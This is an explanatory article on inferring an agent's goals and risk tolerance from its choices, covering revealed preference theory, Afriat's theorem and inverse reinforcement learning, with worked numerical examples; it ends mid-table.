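# Inferring an agent's hidden goals and risk thresholds from its decisions

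## What a decision can tell an observer

An observer who sees an agent's decisions, but not its reasons, can try to infer what the agent wants. The agent may be a shopper, a driver, an animal, a company or a computer program. Economists study this problem as revealed preference, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A related problem is to work out how much risk an agent will accept by observing which risky actions it takes and which it avoids.

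Such inference already works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and computer-science methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The survey also discusses at length what cannot be determined from such records, however many there are.

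### Goals, beliefs and ways of choosing

An agent's action depends on what it wants, what it believes, and how it turns wants and beliefs into a choice, none of which the observer sees. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with people looking for somewhere to eat. Beth's neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe, two branches of a donut store and a noodle shop. She takes a long route to the cafe, although a shorter one is available, and eats there.

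Beth may have taken the long way to the cafe because she likes the cafe best but expects to give in to temptation if she passes the donut store on the short way. Or she may have wanted noodles, set off for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed, and settled for the cafe. Or she may pay little attention to where she is going and pick turnings half at random, which sometimes takes her the long way round. All three explanations fit every step of her walk, but they differ in her goal, her beliefs or how she chooses. The guesses about these also depend on each other. Her walk is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles either way if she knew it was shut.

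Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices, so there is nothing hidden to infer. Beck (2024) sets out to refute this view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In one example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably mispredict what Sam does next. Defenders of the view reply that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that making no claims about psychology keeps the theory general. Beck answers that economists can keep this generality by treating a preference as a mental state defined by its causal role. Sam's case seems decisive against the view for an observer who wants to predict what an agent will do once its beliefs change.

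### The working vocabulary

An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve through its choices. A utility function represents the objective by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A reward function does the same for each step of an activity that continues over time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Beth's liking for the cafe belongs in a utility or reward function, while "at this corner, turn left nine times in ten" is part of a policy. The observer sees actions sampled from the policy and tries to infer the utility or reward function from them.

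For behaviour over time, both fields use the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states (for Beth, the street corners);
- a set of actions (the directions she can take);
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and action;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it.

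With a discount factor of 0.9, a meal five steps away counts for 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the same meal now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and it plans with the transition probabilities it believes to be true. Economists often assume that these match the real probabilities. They call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

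Many decisions are between two options, such as launching or postponing. A threshold is the estimated probability at which the agent switches from one option to the other. When the probability is of some harm, the agent's risk tolerance is the highest estimate at which it still goes ahead. If the agent applies one steady cut-off and the observer knows the agent's own estimates, a launch at an estimated risk of 2% shows that the tolerance is at least 2%, and a cancellation at 5% shows that it is below 5%. Threshold estimation aims to narrow the range between these two figures.

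The observer also has to assume some link between the agent's objective and its policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumed link a behavioural model. For example, an observer who assumes that Beth always acts perfectly on full information has to conclude from her detour that she enjoys long walks. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an earlier article for a general audience, lists the three models behind most IRL methods: perfect optimisation, Boltzmann rationality (explained below), and causal entropy maximisation, in which the agent pursues reward while keeping its actions as varied as it can. Skalse and Abate regard all three as very simple, and as wrong in most real situations.

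Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, mostly deals with single choices among known options and the preferences that could explain them. Afriat's theorem shows how to build a utility function from a finite set of such choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, is a method for finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour across a sequence of situations, where each action affects the next situation.

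### Noisily rational choice

Perfect optimisation fits real records badly. If two people with the same goals stand at the same corner and turn different ways, the model has no explanation for it, and a single slip is enough to refute it. The usual repair is to let better options be more likely without making them certain:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × utility of the option)

This is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, softmax or logit choice. The number β measures how consistently the agent picks the option that is better for it. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation. With two options, the agent picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the difference in utility. For a difference of 1, this probability is 55% at β = 0.2, 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5.

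The formula depends only on the product of β and the utility difference, so a careless agent with a strong preference and a careful agent with a weak one can choose options in the same proportions. An observer therefore has to assume a value for β or a scale for utility. When an activity continues over time, an action's utility must also include the discounted value of everything the action leads to, which makes the reward more ambiguous.

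There are two common arguments for the exponential form. In the one from economics, the agent always takes the option that is best for it, but its choices look noisy because its reasons include passing influences that the observer cannot see. If these influences are drawn independently for each option from the same Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, the observed choices follow the formula exactly. The other argument, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) develops, starts from an agent that does well enough on average without always doing best. Among all the patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions about how the agent chooses.

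Neither argument shows that people choose this way. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, the formula implies that the relative odds of choosing two options never depend on what else is available. Suppose Beth likes the cafe and a donut store equally and goes to each half the time. If an identical donut store opens next door, the formula predicts that she will go to each of the three places a third of the time. Her visits to the cafe fall by a third, although her tastes haven't changed. The model is still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard account of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. The paper also reports that standard approaches hold β fixed.

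### What one choice is worth

A behavioural model gives the probability of an action if the agent has a certain goal. The observer wants the reverse, the probability of the goal given the action, and Bayes' rule makes the conversion. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the rule, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for two rival hypotheses, is:

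odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed action under the one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an observer thinks Beth is equally likely to have either of two goals. Under the cafe goal, the cafe is worth 1 more to her than the donut store, and under the donut goal it is worth 1 less. The observer takes β to be 2. Beth goes to the cafe, which had a probability of 0.881 under the cafe goal and 0.119 under the donut goal. The likelihood ratio is about 7.4. Since the odds started at 1 to 1, they are now about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the cafe goal.

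If Beth goes to the cafe on three days, the ratios multiply, and 7.39 × 7.39 × 7.39 is about 403. At 403 to 1, the cafe goal has a probability of 99.75%. A visit to the donut store would divide the odds by 7.4, so two cafe lunches and one donut lunch give the same odds as a single cafe lunch. An observer who began at 100 to 1 against the cafe goal would favour it by only 4 to 1 after the same three cafe visits. The ratios can be multiplied only if the choices are independent given the goal. If Beth returns on Wednesday only because a friend she met there on Tuesday asked her to, Wednesday's lunch adds little evidence about her goal.

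### When more observations do not help

Suppose instead that both goals favour the same choice. Beth wants either to eat a meal without meat or to save money, and the vegetarian cafe is the cheapest place in the neighbourhood. If the cafe is worth 1 more than the donut store under each goal, she goes to the cafe with a probability of 88% under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether she goes there or not. The table gives the odds between the two goals after a run of visits to the cafe, starting from 1 to 1.

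| Visits in a row | Opposite goals, β = 2 | Opposite goals, β = 0.2 | Goals that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 485 million to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

At a β of 0.2, each choice is weak evidence, so an observer needs to see many more of them. Allowing for the days on which she goes the other way, it takes about 300 choices on average to reach the odds that about four choices give at a β of 2. Where the goals predict the same choice, the odds stay the same however many visits the observer sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence bears on rival hypotheses only through their likelihood ratio.

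Two goals predict the same behaviour from a noisy agent only if they favour the same option by the same margin. If thrift put the cafe ahead by 2 and vegetarianism by only 1, Beth would go there 98% of the time if her goal were thrift and 88% if it were vegetarianism. A long record of her choices would then let an observer who knew β tell the two goals apart. A perfect optimiser's choices reveal less, because it always takes the better option, whatever the margin.

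Econometricians distinguish statistical imprecision, which comes from having a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction to a 1949 article by Koopmans. It uses the term "identified set" for the possibilities that unlimited data would not rule out. In Beth's case, this set contains both vegetarianism and thrift.

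An identified set can still be informative. Suppose an observer sees Beth's lunches from Monday to Thursday but never on Friday, and half of the lunches seen are at the cafe. Her share of cafe lunches over the whole working week must be between 40% (never on Fridays) and 60% (every Friday). Another year of observing Mondays to Thursdays would make the estimate of one half more precise but leave the interval 20 percentage points wide, so a month of observing Fridays would tell the observer more about her weekly share.

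Different combinations of goals and beliefs can likewise explain the same decisions. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within the year. She is indifferent about an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either event, she must put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10%. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies a chance of 25%. Tsakas shows that for any change in the supposed beliefs, some rescaling of the utilities leaves every choice among such bets unchanged. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability rests on choices of this kind, conceded that the problem was serious and wrote,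 "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Risk tolerance is hard to infer for the same reason, because an agent that holds back may think the harm likely or may mind it very much.

An observer can get around this problem by assuming part of the answer. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treats the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and, with some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, infers what servers believe about where to aim. The assumption about the reward is easy to accept in tennis but may not be elsewhere. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

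The other way is to find a choice that separates the possible explanations. If the cafe raises its prices above the donut store's, a thrifty person and a vegetarian would choose different lunches, so Beth's next few meals will help show which motive she has. Tsakas's remedy for the insurance case is similar. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. For any given state of his health, his wife has no reason to care which he received, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs without being affected by her wishes. An observer can calculate the chance she gives to his recovery from how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. The calculation fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because the two probabilities are then the same.

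## Testing whether choices fit any goal at all

All the explanations of Beth's lunches assume that she has some goal. For some kinds of choice, an observer can test that assumption first. Economists have mostly applied such tests to shopping, because prices and a budget show what else the agent could have bought.

### The axioms

By 1938 most economists had stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity. Samuelson thought this left the concept empty, because it could now explain behaviour only circularly. He wanted a theory of demand that did not use it.

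The theory starts from purchases. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost the same or less, the purchase reveals a preference for the first over the second. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires that if one purchase reveals a preference for bundle x over a different bundle y, no other purchase reveals a preference for y over x.

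An agent's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. Suppose it has 2 to spend on a drink each day, and prices change as follows.

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | cocoa |

Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee one day, coffee over cocoa the next, and cocoa over tea the day after. The remaining drink is too expensive each day, so no two days contradict each other, but the three together do. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length. With only two goods, the strong axiom adds nothing to the weak one, as *Transitivity of preferences* explains, so a case like this requires at least three goods.

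Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows what the agent would buy at every price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat took up the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases, according to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019). Under his condition, now called the generalised axiom (GARP), if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, no purchase of y may reveal a strict preference for y over x. GARP is slightly weaker than the strong axiom because it allows ties, so an agent that likes two equally expensive bundles equally well may buy one today and the other tomorrow.

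The name comes from Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), which turned the theory into a practical method. Varian showed how to test a list of purchases for consistency, recover preferences from it and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent buys two goods on two days. On the first day the prices are (1,2), so the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2. The agent buys the bundle (1,2), which is one unit of the first good and two of the second. On the second day the prices are (2,1) and it buys (2,1). On both days it buys more of the more expensive good.

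| Prices | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 5 | 4 | (1,2) |
| (2,1) | 4 | 5 | (2,1) |

On each day the agent paid 5 for one bundle when the other cost 4, so it could have bought the other bundle and spent the remaining 1 on more goods. If it likes having more, its first purchase implies that it strictly prefers (1,2) to (2,1), and its second implies the opposite. So no utility function that rises with the quantities can fit both purchases.

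The condition about liking more is needed. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a function that gives every bundle the same utility fits any purchases, since an indifferent agent might buy anything it can afford. A very mild condition, local non-satiation, is enough to exclude this. It requires that close to every bundle there is another that the agent likes better.

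Write xᵗ for the bundle the agent buys on occasion t, pᵗ for the prices then, and pᵗ·x for what a bundle x costs at those prices. Afriat's theorem states that for any finite list of purchases the following are equivalent:

- some locally non-satiated preference fits all the purchases;
- the purchases satisfy GARP;
- there are numbers uᵗ, and positive numbers λᵗ, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of occasions s and t;
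- some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all the purchases.

Here uᵗ is the utility of xᵗ, the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is how much one more unit of money would have been worth to the agent then. The inequality limits how good the bundle xˢ can be. If xˢ would have cost more than xᵗ at the prices of occasion t, it can be better than xᵗ by at most the value of the extra money. If xˢ would have cost less, it must be worse by at least the value of the money saved, because otherwise the agent would have bought it.

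For the two purchases above, the inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ², where the superscripts show the day. Adding them gives λ¹ + λ² ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ¹ and λ² must both be positive.

Now suppose the agent had bought (2,1) on the first day and (1,2) on the second. Each bundle would have cost 4 and the other 5, so neither purchase would have revealed anything about the other bundle. The inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ². If both λs are 1, any gap between the two utilities from −1 to 1 satisfies them, and the agent may like either bundle better or both the same. Each solution also yields a complete utility function, by the formula

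U(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

With both utilities set to 4, U(a,b) is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Other values produce other functions that fit the choices just as well. So a finite list of budget choices fits either no utility function that satisfies the mild condition or infinitely many.

The theorem also shows that such a list can test little about the shape of a utility function. If some locally non-satiated preference fits the list, so does a concave utility function, roughly one in which further units of the same goods add less and less. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that no set of purchases at fixed unit prices can therefore refute concavity or continuity.

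### How far choices fall short

Dziewulski and colleagues say that real purchase records very often violate GARP. A single inconsistency is enough to violate it, so economists also measure how severe the violation is, usually with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index.

To compute the index, the observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that would have cost at most e times what the agent paid. Lowering e first discards comparisons with bundles that cost nearly as much as the agent paid. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which GARP holds, meaning no contradictions remain. In the two-good example, the agent paid 5 on both days and the rejected bundle cost 4, a ratio of 0.8. At any e above 0.8, the two strict preferences contradict each other. At 0.8 they become ties, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.8.

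Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the index's shortfall from 1 as the share of its budget the agent may be wasting. An index of 0.8 means that some increasing utility function ranks each purchased bundle at least as high as every bundle that cost up to 80% as much, though bundles that cost between 80% and 100% as much may rank higher. The index does not measure the share of choices that were rational, and it does not distinguish an agent with no goal from one that pursues a goal badly.

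Varian applied such measures to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who worked for tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and clothes. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled prices, so that some goods were four times as expensive in one week as in another. Twenty-nine patients never violated GARP. The other nine had indices from 0.81 to 0.99, with seven above 0.92. Varian concluded that the patients' behaviour was very close to optimal.

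One score for a whole record can mislead, though. The patient who scored 0.81 made one poor purchase, in the fifth week. Varian's refined measure scores each week separately, and no other week fell below 0.99. The index can also miss a contradiction. Suppose an agent buys (1,2) at prices (1,1), when (2,1) would have cost the same, and then buys (2,1) at prices (2,1), when (1,2) would have been cheaper. This violates GARP, but the first comparison drops out for any e below 1, so the index is still 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this flaw arises only from exact ties. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) uses the index to score language models.

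### Budgets that could expose inconsistency

A good score is weak evidence of a goal if an agent without one would have scored just as well. Suppose prices stay at (1,2) while the agent's budget rises from 5 to 10, and it spends everything both times. It couldn't have afforded its second purchase with the first budget, so its choices cannot contradict each other, even if it chooses at random. An agent can fail the test only if the budget lines cross, so that under each budget it can afford some of what it might buy under the other.

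Even when two budget lines cross, the test is weak. Suppose an agent has 5 to spend at prices (1,2) and again at (2,1), and each time divides the money between the goods uniformly at random. It contradicts itself only if it spends more than two thirds of the money on the more expensive good both times. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so a random buyer passes the test 89% of the time. A perfect optimiser always passes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 9/8, and two consistent purchases are very weak evidence that the agent has a goal.

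*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the comparison with random buyers to Gary Becker in 1962, and credits Bronars, in 1987, with working out how often such buyers would fail the tests. The rate varies widely from test to test. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experiment on whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, random choices would pass one comparison of two decisions 43% of the time, but would pass the strictest test on the full set of decisions only about once in ten million.

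Passing even that strict a test rules out only randomness. A program that always splits its spending equally between two goods will satisfy GARP at all prices, because an equal split maximises the product of the two quantities. The program doesn't compare bundles, but it makes the same purchases as an agent that compares them and picks the one with the largest product.

### Restricting what utility may depend on

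In Afriat's theorem, utility depends only on the quantities the agent buys. If utility may depend on anything, every agent maximises some utility function. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, constructs one by rating everything the agent did, taken as a single history, higher than any other history. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, whose utility function could assign 1 to that exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else.

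The choices of the buyer of the two goods can be made consistent in the same way. If "(1,2) on the first day" and "(2,1) on the second day" count as different outcomes from the same bundles on other days, the two purchases cannot contradict each other.

The objection is correct, but such a utility function is no use to an observer, who can write it down only after the behaviour is over and cannot predict from it what the agent will do next. To make predictions, the observer has to limit what the utility may depend on, and different limits lead to different tests.

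If the buyer likes expensive things because they are expensive, a utility function that includes prices could explain both purchases. But the purchases don't fit a model described by Dziewulski and colleagues, in which the agent enjoys goods and dislikes spending money. Such an agent is better off on a day when the bundle it bought would have been cheaper. The first day's bundle would have cost 4 instead of 5 on the second day, so the agent should prefer the second day's prices. The second day's bundle would likewise have been cheaper on the first day, so the agent should also prefer the first day's prices, which is a contradiction.

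Limiting which utility functions are allowed can also make the test stricter. In another example from the same survey, the "goods" are payments that depend on which of two equally likely events happens. At prices (2,1), the agent spends 2 on a payment of 1 if the first event happens, though 2 would also have bought a payment of 2 if the second happens. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but the agent has turned down a one-in-two chance of 2 for a one-in-two chance of 1. No utility function that always assigns a higher value to better odds of more money is consistent with that choice. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) surveys these stricter tests for choices under risk, under uncertainty and over time.

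An agent that fails one of these tests may have no stable goal, or it may care about something the observer left out, and the observer cannot tell which from the purchases alone.

### Beliefs and desires in the same choice

Buying the smaller payment looks foolish only because the two events were equally likely and money was worth the same in either case. An agent that thought the first event more likely, or expected to need money more if it happened, might reasonably have bought it.

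In Savage's framework, which Tsakas's insurance case challenged, an agent chooses among acts, and each act has an outcome in every possible state of the world. With two states, an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms chooses as if it gave each act the value

π₁ × u₁(outcome in state 1) + π₂ × u₂(outcome in state 2)

where π₁ and π₂ are its probabilities for the states. Savage used the same utility function in both states, and on that assumption the choices determine the probabilities. Without it, only the products matter, which is why a rescaling of the utilities could offset any change in the supposed beliefs in the insurance case.

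For the purchase above, suppose that utility is proportional to money within each state. If money is worth the same in both states, the agent must give the first event a probability of at least 2/3. If money is worth twice as much to the agent when the first event happens, the minimum probability falls to 1/2, and if it is worth eight times as much, to 1/5.

Savage's axioms require an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Its choices can show that it breaks this rule, but not whether it cares about the outcomes equally strongly in every state. Someone who always prefers more money to less, but would value it three times as much after a house fire, still satisfies the axioms.

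The ambiguity is smaller if the observer knows one of the two parts. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who sees only how often an agent takes each action, with a judge's bail decisions as an example. Suppose a judge releases nine defendants in ten, and the observer knows that the judge's cut-off is a 20% chance of reoffending. The average chance must then be between 0 and 20% among those released, and between 20% and 100% among those detained. Over all defendants, the judge must expect between 2% and 28% to reoffend.

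The same reasoning can also run from the judge's beliefs to the cut-off. If the observer knows that the judge expects half of all defendants to reoffend, and the judge still releases 90% of them, the cut-off must be at least 44%. But Doval and colleagues point out that when both the beliefs and the utilities are unknown, any release rate can be explained, because the judge might be indifferent between releasing and detaining.

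### Whether preference is the same as choice

The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices alone can't establish whether an agent is consistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which appears to violate the weak axiom. Yet the guest has the same clear aim in both cases, to eat an apple without taking the last one.

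An observer can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but has to know something about manners to see that this is the right distinction. Sen had also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would be better for them. Their choices are then a poor guide to their own welfare.

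The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the problem of false belief, as Beck does with the spoonful of wasabi. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to life with her. For Hausman, a preference is a comparison of alternatives, all things considered, and people also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as tomorrow's weather.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the narrower view by arguing that economics makes no claims about psychology. On their account, a utility function is just a compact description of consistent choices, so evidence that people think in some other way does not count against the theory.

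Consistency does help somewhat in forecasting demand. Suppose an observer has seen only the two-good buyer's first purchase, (1,2) at prices (1,2), and knows that the buyer will next have 5 to spend at prices (2,1). If the buyer is consistent, it will spend less than two thirds of that on the first good. The observer can forecast this without knowing why the buyer likes either good.

The forecast holds only while the buyer's beliefs and circumstances stay the same, as the wasabi case showed. Sen's and Hausman's objections therefore do not affect Afriat's theorem, but they are strong reasons not to assume that a utility function that fits an agent's purchases is the agent's actual goal.

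## Recovering a reward from behaviour over time

A shopper's purchase today may not affect what is for sale tomorrow, but a robot that moves to another room changes what it can do next. To explain the move, an observer has to work out how much of its appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this, and most of its difficulties arise because the observer can infer only the sum of the two from behaviour.

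### From a policy to the rewards that fit it

Engineers studied this problem first. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law, a rule that turns the measured state of a machine into a command, and sought to find all the performance measures that would make it optimal. He solved this for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs.

For example, suppose a controller sets the speed u at which an error x changes, and always chooses u = −kx. If the running cost is q·x² + ρ·u², the best k is the square root of q/ρ. An observer who measures k = 2 can conclude that the controller weighs error four times as heavily as effort. Because the observer assumed the form of the cost, only its overall scale remains unknown.

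Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) dropped the assumption of quadratic costs and asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal in a Markov decision process. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the agent's policy, its discount factor γ and all the transition probabilities. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and V for the list of values, meaning the expected discounted reward from each state onwards. The matrix P_π holds the next-state probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a holds them when it takes action a instead. The derivation, most of which appears in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has three steps:

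1. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average: P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state, for every action a.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

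This is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because both sides are then zero. Any other constant reward also satisfies them, just as a utility function that rates every bundle the same fits any set of purchases.

For example, a robot might be in a row of three rooms. In rooms 1 and 2 it can stay or move to the next room, and in room 3 it can only stay. The discount factor is 0.5, and the observer sees that the robot always moves on until it reaches room 3. The inequalities reduce to two conditions: R₃ must be at least R₂, and R₁ must be at most the average of R₂ and R₃. Here are some rewards that meet both.

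| Rewards in rooms 1, 2 and 3 | What the robot would be after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | nothing |
| 0, 0, 1 | being in room 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | getting out of room 1 |
| 0, −0.5, 1 | being in room 3, despite disliking room 2 |

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The main IRL methods differ in how they choose among these candidates. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Doubling all the rewards would double every margin, so the rewards need a limit, such as between 0 and 1. In the three rooms, the advantage of moving on over staying is proportional to R₃ − R₂ in room 2 and to (R₂ + R₃)/2 − R₁ in room 1, and the sum of the two is largest for the rewards 0, 0, 1. That is a reasonable guess, but the method would infer the same rewards for a robot that liked room 2 as much as room 3. Rawat and Rust report a further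 objection from Ziebart and colleagues, that the method assumes the demonstrator's policy is clearly better than the alternatives, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed, distance from other cars and lane changes. A policy's feature counts are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates, and its total reward is the sum of these counts with the same weights. If the features are the three rooms, the robot's counts from room 1 are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Any policy with those counts earns the same total whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the counts does as well as the demonstrator. The learner does not need to find the right weights to do this, and matching the counts does not identify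 them.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. In their Bayesian IRL, the observer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, uses the noisy-choice formula to calculate how probable the observed actions are under each, and applies Bayes' rule. There are too many reward functions to list, so a computer draws a random sample in proportion to their updated probabilities. If two reward functions predict the same policy, their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the maximum-margin answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours zeros, so the margin method implicitly relies on a prior too.

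Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, returns to feature counts. Of all the policies that match the demonstrator's counts, it selects the most random one, so as to assume no more than the record requires. The original version measured the randomness of whole paths, including luck in the transitions, and this biased it towards risk-seeking behaviour wherever outcomes are uncertain. A version from 2010 uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The solution is a noisily rational policy that looks ahead. With the β of the noisy-choice formula set to 1, it satisfies

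Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing with the same policy, and π(a|s) is the probability of that action. The observer finds the feature weights θ by maximum likelihood, and the gradient is simple:

gradient of the log-likelihood = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under θ

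The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and computes the resulting policy and its expected feature counts. It then raises the weight of every feature that the demonstrator accumulated more of than predicted and lowers the others. It repeats these steps until the expected counts match the demonstrator's.

Suppose the robot chooses noisily by these formulas, values each step in room 3 at 1, and cares about nothing else. Starting from room 1, its discounted count for room 3 is 0.242. An observer who begins with a weight of 0 on that room expects a count of 0.175. The gradient is the difference, 0.067, so the observer raises the weight until it reaches 1, where the expected count is also 0.242. The method recovers the right weight because the observer assumed that only room 3 could matter.

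Economists had already derived the same formulas for their dynamic discrete choice models, which extend the hidden-influences account of noisy choice to behaviour over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with matching scales, both models give the same policy for the same reward, and so the same distribution of observed behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell from any record of states and actions whether an agent's choices vary because of hidden influences or a taste for variety. Rawat and Rust find the economic explanation more natural, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. In practice, the equivalence lets an observer use theorems from either field with both models.

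### Potentials

For a noisy agent of this kind, the ambiguity has an exact form. Give every state s an arbitrary number h(s), called its potential, and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected h(next state) − h(s)

The new reward leads to the same policy as the old one. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for −h(starting state), which the agent can't influence. Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation, called potential-based shaping, in 1999.

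Suppose the robot's true reward is 1 for each step in room 3 and 0 otherwise, and the potentials of rooms 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 4 and 0. Moving from room 1 to room 2 now earns 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2, and moving from room 2 to room 3 earns 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4. The table also gives the value of each action if the robot acts optimally afterwards.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value, true | Value, shaped |
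|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Room 1, move on | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room 2, stay | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Room 2, move on | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Room 3, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

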